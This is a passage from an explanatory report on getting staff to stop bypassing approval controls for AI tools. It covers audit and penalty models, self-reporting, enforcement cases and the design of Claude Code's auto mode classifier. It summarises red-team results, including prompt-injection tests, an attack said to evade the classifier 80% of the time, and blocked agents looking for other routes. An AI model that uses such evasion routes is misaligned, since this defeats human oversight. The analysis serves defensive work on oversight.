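The result changes if the firm can commit to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than 10% of actions, chosen at random, and staff believe it, the expected penalty for a bypass is just over $100. Waiting for approval is then always the better choice, so bypass stops in the model.

Credibly announcing the audit rate also costs the firm much less. In the original equilibrium, the firm loses an average of $20 per action, either on the audit or through undetected bypass (5% of $400). With a credible announcement, it audits a tenth of actions, which costs about $2 per action. A larger penalty also becomes useful, because at $2,000 the firm could announce a rate just above 5% and spend about $1 per action.

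An announced audit rate is hard to maintain. Once staff comply, audits find no bypasses month after month, and a manager looking for savings will ask why the firm pays for them. If staff expect the firm to cut audits, announcing the rate has no effect. The firm can make cuts harder by letting software pick the sample, giving the audit team a budget that product managers can't reduce, and publishing the number of audits each quarter. It should announce the rate but not which actions it will check.

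The computer scientists Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, built a more general model in which the auditor publishes its strategy first and the employee then responds. Their example is a hospital that audits staff access to patient records. The auditor can inspect only one of several possible targets, so it chooses a probability for each. It also chooses the punishment, and its result if the employee violates the rule at a target is

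*pU*(audited) + (1 − *p*)*U*(not audited) − *ax*

Here *p* is the chance of an audit at that target, each *U* is the value of an outcome to the auditor, and *x* is the punishment level. The letter *a*, which stood for the audit rate above, is now the hospital's loss per unit of punishment. The hospital loses *ax* whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines make staff fearful, and fearful staff may work less well.

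A simplified example shows how penalties and audits work together. Bypassing review of a prompt change is worth $100 to an employee, and bypassing approval of a new tool is worth $60. The auditor has time to check only one of the two. The smallest penalty that deters both is $160, provided the auditor checks the prompt change 62.5% of the time and the tool 37.5%, so that the expected penalties equal the gains of $100 and $60. With a $120 penalty, no split of the auditor's time deters both. A $300 penalty would make staff more afraid without adding any deterrence.

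Blocki and colleagues found that a firm can't always find the best penalty through small adjustments, because its results may improve, worsen and improve again as the penalty rises. Their method computes a near-best penalty efficiently, but only if someone can supply a figure for the harm that fear of punishment does to the firm, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI teams. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends this work to several auditors and a separate punishment for each target, so that skipping a release review can carry a heavier penalty than skipping sign-off on a note-taking app. It also covers managers who audit only their own staff.

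In these models, auditing a violation proves it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a paper on audit policy, lists noisy or partial verification among its open problems. This is a serious omission for a firm whose logs can't distinguish an engineer's actions from those of the engineer's coding agent.

### When a fine becomes a price

A well-known field experiment found that a fine can make a violation more attractive, whereas all of these models assume that any fine, however small, makes it less attractive. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late.

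The researchers counted late parents for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, but it did not rise at the four comparison centres. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, and lateness stayed at the higher level for the rest of the study.

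Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Before the fine, parents may have felt that arriving late took advantage of a teacher's goodwill, and afterwards that they were buying extra childcare. Or parents may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from its introduction of the fine that the worst outcome was a 10-shekel fine. Either would explain why abolishing the fine didn't restore the old behaviour.

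A fine for skipping review could fail in the same way. An engineer who has been waiting for review out of respect for colleagues may decide that saving an afternoon is worth $50, and once the firm has set that price, it can't easily withdraw it.

However, the experiment involved only ten day-care centres in one city. The fine was under 1% of the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine of 200 shekels would have increased lateness. Parents are also customers, and a day-care centre has less power over them than an employer has over its staff. The safest lesson is to avoid small, fixed charges for bypass. Temporary loss of the right to merge code without supervision is harder to mistake for a price, especially if repeated bypasses bring heavier consequences.

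### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) showed that a smaller penalty for people who report their own violations needn't weaken deterrence. The reduced penalty should roughly equal what an offender would expect to lose by staying silent.

In the earlier example, a 9% chance of a $1,111 penalty is an expected loss of $100. Suppose the firm charges $95 to anyone who reports their own bypass before an investigation begins. An engineer who has already bypassed the control loses slightly less by reporting it. For an engineer who is still deciding, the expected loss from a bypass falls only from $100 to $95, so almost nobody who would have waited for approval now has a reason to bypass.

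When engineers report their own bypasses, the firm saves most of the cost of enforcement because it needn't detect those bypasses or work out who caused them. It can also repair the damage sooner and investigate the remaining cases more thoroughly. These savings depend on the firm continuing to look for unreported bypasses. If it stops looking, engineers risk no penalty by staying silent, and they will stop reporting.

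Staff respond to how likely they think a penalty is, not to the actual chance. If engineers put it at 2% rather than 9%, they see an expected cost of only $22 for staying silent, and nobody will pay $95 to confess. A firm with a poor record of detection therefore has to keep the cost of confessing very low, at least until staff have seen it catch others.

In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports of this kind to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. If the aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of a reported violation some other way, it will generally not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they sent the report within ten days. It can still record that a violation took place.

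The protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not follow another FAA finding against the same person in the previous five years. A workaround is deliberate by definition, so it fails the first condition. A firm that copied the FAA's rule would protect an engineer who mistook the live system for the test copy, but not one who skipped review to repair a failing service.

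### Error, risky habit and recklessness

Safety specialists have a broader approach called just culture, which bases the response on the kind of choice a person made. David Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) made it influential in healthcare.

| Behaviour | Example with an AI control | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the person didn't mean to depart from the rule | An engineer edits the live prompt, thinking it is the test copy | Support the person and change the system that made the slip easy |
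| Risky habit: the person departs from the rule but doesn't see the danger, or thinks it justified | A developer allows every Python command because the whole team does | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the habit |
| Recklessness: the person knows the risk is serious and unjustified, and ignores it | After a reviewer refuses a release on safety grounds, an engineer switches off the check and releases it | Penalise the person |

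Most bypass probably falls in the middle row, where a conversation is the right first response. The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test, in which the investigator asks whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same. If most would have, punishing one person is unfair and won't change the conditions that led to the bypass.

Under just culture, the response depends on the employee's choice, whether or not it caused harm. Deterrence theory also supports this. If one bypass in a thousand causes harm and the firm punishes only those, the chance of a penalty can't exceed 0.1%, so the penalty would have to exceed $100,000 to deter an engineer who gains $100 from a bypass. If the firm also punishes reckless bypasses that do no damage, penalties can be much smaller and still deter. In practice, managers find it hard to ignore the outcome, and the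 same shortcut looks more reckless after an outage.

Leniency towards staff who report their own bypasses can invite abuse. Unlimited amnesty removes the official deterrent for anyone willing to fill in a form, so an engineer could skip review every day, report it every evening and never wait for approval. Staff can also learn to describe recklessness as habit.

Limits on the amnesty prevent most abuse of it. The firm can refuse leniency to anyone who conceals a bypass, reports it only after an investigation has begun, or repeats it after coaching. Someone who reports every day also gives the firm a complete list of their bypasses, so it knows far more about them than about someone who stays silent. And if twenty people report the same bypass in a month, the approval rule is probably at fault. Some abuse will remain, since people who are good at explaining themselves will get more second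 chances than they deserve. For minor bypasses, the information is usually worth tolerating that abuse. It may not be for the release of a dangerous model, where even a first offence is unacceptable.

### Penalties for managers and firms

Penalizing only the employee has a limited effect, and the employee may have had little control over the deadline that led to the bypass. Managers set deadlines, decide how many reviewers to hire and choose whom to excuse, so they should bear part of the penalty.

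A simple penalty is to reduce a manager's bonus when their team has a high bypass rate. The rate has to come from reconciliation or random audits by people outside the team. If it included self-reports, managers would have a reason to discourage them, and managers who audited their own staff would have a reason to overlook bypasses.

Fines on firms can reflect harm to outsiders, which no employee could pay for. The closest large example comes from Wall Street. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires financial firms to keep records of business messages, but staff at many firms, including senior managers, had moved these conversations to WhatsApp and personal texts. As with unapproved AI use, the work left the systems that the employer could monitor.

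Between December 2021 and autumn 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms over such messages and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, or roughly $20 million per firm. It substantially reduced penalties for firms that reported themselves. In one group of settlements in September 2023, Perella Weinberg, which had reported itself, paid $2.5 million, while the others paid between $8 million and $35 million. A year later, Qatalyst Partners paid nothing after reporting itself, cooperating and fixing the problem. These firms differed in size and in the extent of their violations, so the gap overstates the discount for self-reporting, but a penalty of zero gives other firms a clear reason to report themselves.

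The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had penalised individual employees by amounts from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million, depending on how many off-channel messages they had sent, how senior they were and whether they had ignored warnings. There is no public count of off-channel messages before and after the cases, so it isn't known how far the penalties changed behaviour and how far they only taught people to delete messages.

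The EU AI Act applies the same idea to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and whether the firm reported it.

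These fines won't apply to a typical approval bypass. The Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people and to keep logs, but it doesn't specify who must approve a change to a prompt or a coding agent's command. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to covering approval controls. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework, and it lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its own framework. If a framework promises a sign-off before release, skipping the sign-off could be a violation. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's revenue, and bad publicity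 may deter it more.

### Two recent cases of individual sanctions

Published cases of penalties for bypassing AI approval controls are hard to find. Two cases from 2026 are related, but neither involves an approval.

A partner at KPMG Australia used AI to cheat in an internal test about AI. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), the partner uploaded training material to an AI platform to help answer the questions. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 (about €6,000) and made them retake the test. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* says that the fine will come out of the partner's future income, and that the firm had identified 28 cases of AI-related misconduct that financial year, after introducing new monitoring tools in 2024.

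KPMG did well on speed and attribution. *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (Accounting Times, 2026) reported that the partner took the training in July and the firm's detection software flagged the breach in August. But the 28 cases are only those the firm caught, and the A$10,000 fine is probably a small part of a partner's income.

The self-reporting arrangements were weaker. According to The Irish Times, Australia's corporate regulator said that audit firms don't have to report such misconduct, because individual partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional body. A senator called the system "toothless". Kaplow and Shavell's argument works only if people who stay silent run a real risk of punishment and those who confess get a lower penalty. The article mentions neither condition.

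The US audit regulator had already fined KPMG Australia $450,000 in 2021 because its auditors had cheated on internal tests, and ordered it to fix its procedures (Ho, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). The fine didn't end the cheating, though it may have reduced it or prompted the monitoring that caught the partner. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether it did either.

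In the second case, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers in 2026 after an investigation. The company said the investigation confirmed that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It didn't say what the information was or how they had mishandled it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

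Outsiders can't judge from this whether the sanction was fair. Its effect on other staff depends on what they think it was for. They will take more care with documents if they think it was for leaking research, but if they think it was for raising safety concerns, some may also keep quiet about a skipped review, and the firm would lose reports that logs can't replace.

Whistleblower protection is meant to prevent that second effect. SB 53 prohibits developers of advanced AI from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the Act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. These protections can make detection more likely where software is least useful, for example when a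 colleague knows that a reviewer approves everything unread.

The protection is narrow. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not documents sent to a private research group. It also leaves out most engineers, who aren't responsible for managing catastrophic risks, and most bypasses, which don't threaten a catastrophe. The law protects the act of reporting but not the reporter's earlier conduct. An engineer who wants to admit skipping a review still depends on the employer's promise of leniency, so the employer should put that promise in writing before anyone needs it.

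## Making the approved route faster than the bypass

A firm can reduce bypass by shortening the wait for approval instead of raising the penalty. The engineer in the earlier example, whose time is worth $100 an hour, expects a bypass to cost $110 and so skips any wait longer than 66 minutes. To deter that engineer from skipping a two-hour wait, the firm could raise the penalty from $1,000 to $1,900. Alternatively, it could cut the wait to an hour, which would also save time for everyone who already complies.

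Most of the published evidence is about automated approval. Published work on risk sorting, authorised exceptions and changed rewards offers advice and descriptions of practice but almost no measurements.

### Sorting requests by risk

The simplest way to shorten the approval queue is to have people review only the actions that are hard to undo or that affect others, and have software clear the rest.

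Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day for 100 requests, or three minutes each. If rules clear 70 of them automatically, the reviewer has ten minutes for each of the other 30. The firm could instead allow five minutes each, which is still more than three. The reviews would then take 150 minutes, and people would get their answers sooner.

The gain is smaller if the reviewer was already skimming routine requests. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 70 routine requests already had 7.7 minutes for each of the others, so sorting adds only 2.3 minutes to each.

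Sorting also means nobody reviews a dangerous request that the rules clear by mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewer catches 40% of dangerous requests at three minutes each and 70% at ten. If the rules wrongly clear one dangerous request in ten, the firm catches 63% overall (0.9 × 0.7), still well above 40%. If they clear more than 43% of dangerous requests, the firm would do better without them. A firm can estimate this error by having people review a random sample of the requests the rules cleared.

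Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that runs when staff deploy software on Borg, the system that runs the company's services. Services that can reach user data or other sensitive information normally have to run reviewed code, while test and development jobs without such access can run with fewer controls. Changes to a service's policy also need review, so an engineer can't avoid the check by quietly relaxing the policy.

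According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's auto mode blocks certain types of action by default, including deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage and granting access permissions. It allows editing files in the working directory, making read-only web requests and installing packages that the project already declares. A firm could use these lists as a first draft of its own rules on which actions need human review.

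Such lists need constant upkeep. Anthropic has blocked additional actions in at least seven versions of Claude Code and has also relaxed some rules. Before version 2.1.203, auto mode blocked every direct push to a repository's default branch. It now allows these pushes unless their content breaks another rule.

Sorting actions by type fails when an agent can get the same effect another way. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, because version control can usually undo them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the agents' state-changing actions (36.8%) escaped the check because they were edits of this kind. Agents often edited a file when an expected command-line tool was missing.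 Ordinary requests are usually clearer, so this share may not apply to everyday work.

### How auto mode handles a request

With automated approval, a model judges the requests that fixed rules can't settle. When Ana's agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code handles it roughly as follows:

1. It applies the rules that Ana and her employer have written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt for Ana, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the action run.
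2. It ignores any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands. The permission stays in Ana's settings file and applies again if she switches to another mode.
3. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project.
4. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a second model, the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.
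5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking Ana. Auto mode resumes if she approves the action.

The classifier reads Ana's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

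The second stage trades safety for convenience. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Returning to manual approval works only if someone is there to answer. In March 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code would end an unattended session after repeated blocks. Its later documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can keep looking for another route.

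### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

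Harm at or above that level, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at the other severity levels.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

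Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so people may have used manual mode more often where there was more to damage. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. These effects would bias a comparison of the two modes in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

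Users chose their own mode, which also weakens Anthropic's claim of about 25% more pull requests. The figure doesn't measure how much of the extra code was good.

If the gain is real, it moves the queue from command approval to code review. The reviewer in the earlier example would receive ten requests an hour instead of eight, and at that rate the backlog grows without limit. A firm that automates command approval may therefore need more code reviewers, or staff will start to skip the review.

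### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

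An independent test found a much smaller benefit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request carelessly would cause harm. Compared with no approval at all, auto mode reduced the share of tasks that caused harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. It also reduced the share completed safely from 57.4% to 44.0%, partly because the agent more often declined the task or stopped to ask.

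In a second set of 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harm in a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. As with the `python3 setup.py` prompt described earlier, the command's text didn't reveal the danger.

The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. They also used different software for the runs without approval, which may account for some of the gap.

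Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the approving model what changed. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing the built-in classifier in Claude Code with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. In their own software, Caper took about three seconds to approve a command and blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks.

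Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the second set of tasks, so this result also needs independent confirmation. Caper can't undo a message that has left the computer, so it blocks network access during the trial run. A malicious tool might also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends.

The software developer Simon Willison reports that another outsider, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, found an attack that he says gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

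### What a firm gives up by relying on the classifier

Auto mode guards against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it does little to stop a developer who wants to skip a review. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call when the researchers put the instruction in the user's message. A developer can also switch to another mode. A firm that requires a second person's approval therefore has to enforce it elsewhere, such as on the repository server, or write "deny" rules, which apply even in the mode that skips prompts.

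If a firm relies on one classifier that misses a type of command, the classifier is likely to miss it for every developer, whereas 1,000 people will at least sometimes disagree. An update can also change the classifier's decisions without anyone at the firm choosing the change. To detect this, the firm can test the classifier on the same set of dangerous and harmless commands after each update and compare the results.

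Frequent blocks don't prove that the classifier is useful, because false alarms alone could produce them. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, as evidence of the classifier's value. But if each session contains 25 harmless actions and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of such actions, about 9.5% of sessions will have at least one false block.

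Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Reviewers may catch more dangerous commands if they see fewer routine prompts, since the paid testers caught more early in a session than late. But even early on, the testers missed most of them, so a firm should measure how well both its reviewers and its classifier catch dangerous commands.

### Authorised exceptions

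Some work can't wait even for a fast approval. If a chatbot starts revealing customers' names at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty should be able to change its prompt at once. To keep this from becoming an ordinary bypass, the firm can require a reason, set a time limit, alert someone immediately and review the change afterwards.

At Google, a developer can use an emergency flag to deploy unreviewed code but has to give a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't meet the current policy, including emergency deployments.

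GitHub offers a slower kind of exception. It can block uploads of code containing a password or other secret. GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* explains that an organisation can require contributors to ask a designated reviewer before overriding the block. Without this feature, contributors can override it at their own discretion.

| | Google's emergency override | GitHub's bypass request |
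|---|---|---|
| Approval | Not needed before deployment | Needed before the upload |
| Reason | Required | Not among the details GitHub lists for reviewers |
| Alert | Security team and service owners | Email to reviewers |
| Time limit | None stated, but daily checks | Request expires after 7 days |
| Later review | Owners deal with jobs that break policy | None described |

The difference suits the risks, because Google can replace a faulty program after restoring the service, whereas a password may be stolen soon after someone uploads it. But a contributor who has to wait close to seven days for an answer has a strong reason to find another route.

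Neither system is an exact model for urgent changes to a prompt. A 24-hour limit would be reasonable, but automatically restoring the old prompt when the limit expires could bring back the fault that the change fixed. It would be safer to alert a senior reviewer, who can approve the new text or replace it.

### How exceptions become routine

An exception that takes five minutes will attract people who face a two-hour review. If nobody questions the first few, staff learn that "urgent" is enough of a reason. At 30 minutes each, three exceptions a month take an hour and a half to review afterwards, but 60 take 30 hours, and a busy reviewer will probably start to approve them unread.

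Standing permissions can become common. In Claude Code, almost half of active command-line users have one, usually with no stated reason or end date.

A firm can watch for this by counting exceptions by team and reason. Unnecessary overrides are another useful sign. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the system logs every use of its emergency override, called "breakglass", even when the software would have passed the normal check. Staff may be overriding the check out of habit in these cases, although a fault in the checking system could also explain it. According to Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion*, Google Cloud can also report an override as a possible attack, because an intruder could use breakglass too.

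If the same reason for exceptions keeps coming up, the firm should change the rule or speed up the review. It should let software approve the exceptions, as GitHub allows, only if the software checks something a reviewer would have checked.

Later review is also a poor replacement for a check beforehand. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google first used its deployment check only to monitor violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now monitors only briefly, to confirm the rules are correct, and then enforces them. This is the company's own account of a product it sells, and neither this account nor Google's technical paper reports how often staff use the emergency override.

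### Changing what the firm rewards

A firm can start by limiting how long an approval request may wait, for example to two working hours. When the limit passes, the request should go to another reviewer. If the system approved it automatically instead, reviewers could clear the queue by doing nothing. Faster tools won't help for long, though, if the firm still rewards only output.

A time limit on its own also encourages reviewers to skim. The firm should report waiting times next to the results of seeded tests, so that a team that answers in ten minutes but misses every planted request doesn't look efficient. It should publish the longest waits as well as the average. If 90 requests take 20 minutes and ten take eight hours, the average is 66 minutes, but the ten people who waited all day are the most likely to bypass the next review.

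Team targets can include bypass and rework as well as output. Suppose one team merges 100 changes, of which 12 need rework and another six go live without approval. A second team merges 90, all with approval, and four need rework. The first team has the higher output, but only 82 of its changes are approved and need no rework, compared with 86 of the second team's.

If bypasses were simply subtracted from the total, a team that skipped a review to finish two extra changes would still gain, much as the day-care centres' fines let parents pay to be late. It's safer to report bypasses separately and withhold any speed bonus from a team that exceeds a set bypass rate. As with managers' bonuses, the count should come from reconciliation rather than from the team itself.

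Managers should be accountable for how long the approval queue gets as well as for bypass, since they can shorten the queue by hiring reviewers, moving a deadline or dropping an approval step that never catches a problem. A manager who asks for twice as much code should have to show who will review it.

No published trials seem to have tested waiting limits or these performance measures for AI approvals. Incentive theory supports the general idea, but the specific limits and targets are advice. The nearest practical experience again comes from Google, which shares data internally on how well its systems meet the deployment rules. Google says the biggest influence on success when it made the rules mandatory was finding someone in each product group to lead the change. It first asked for volunteers among teams that saw an immediate benefit, and later named an accountable owner in every product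 team. It also automated many manual compliance checks, so teams could meet the rules with less work.
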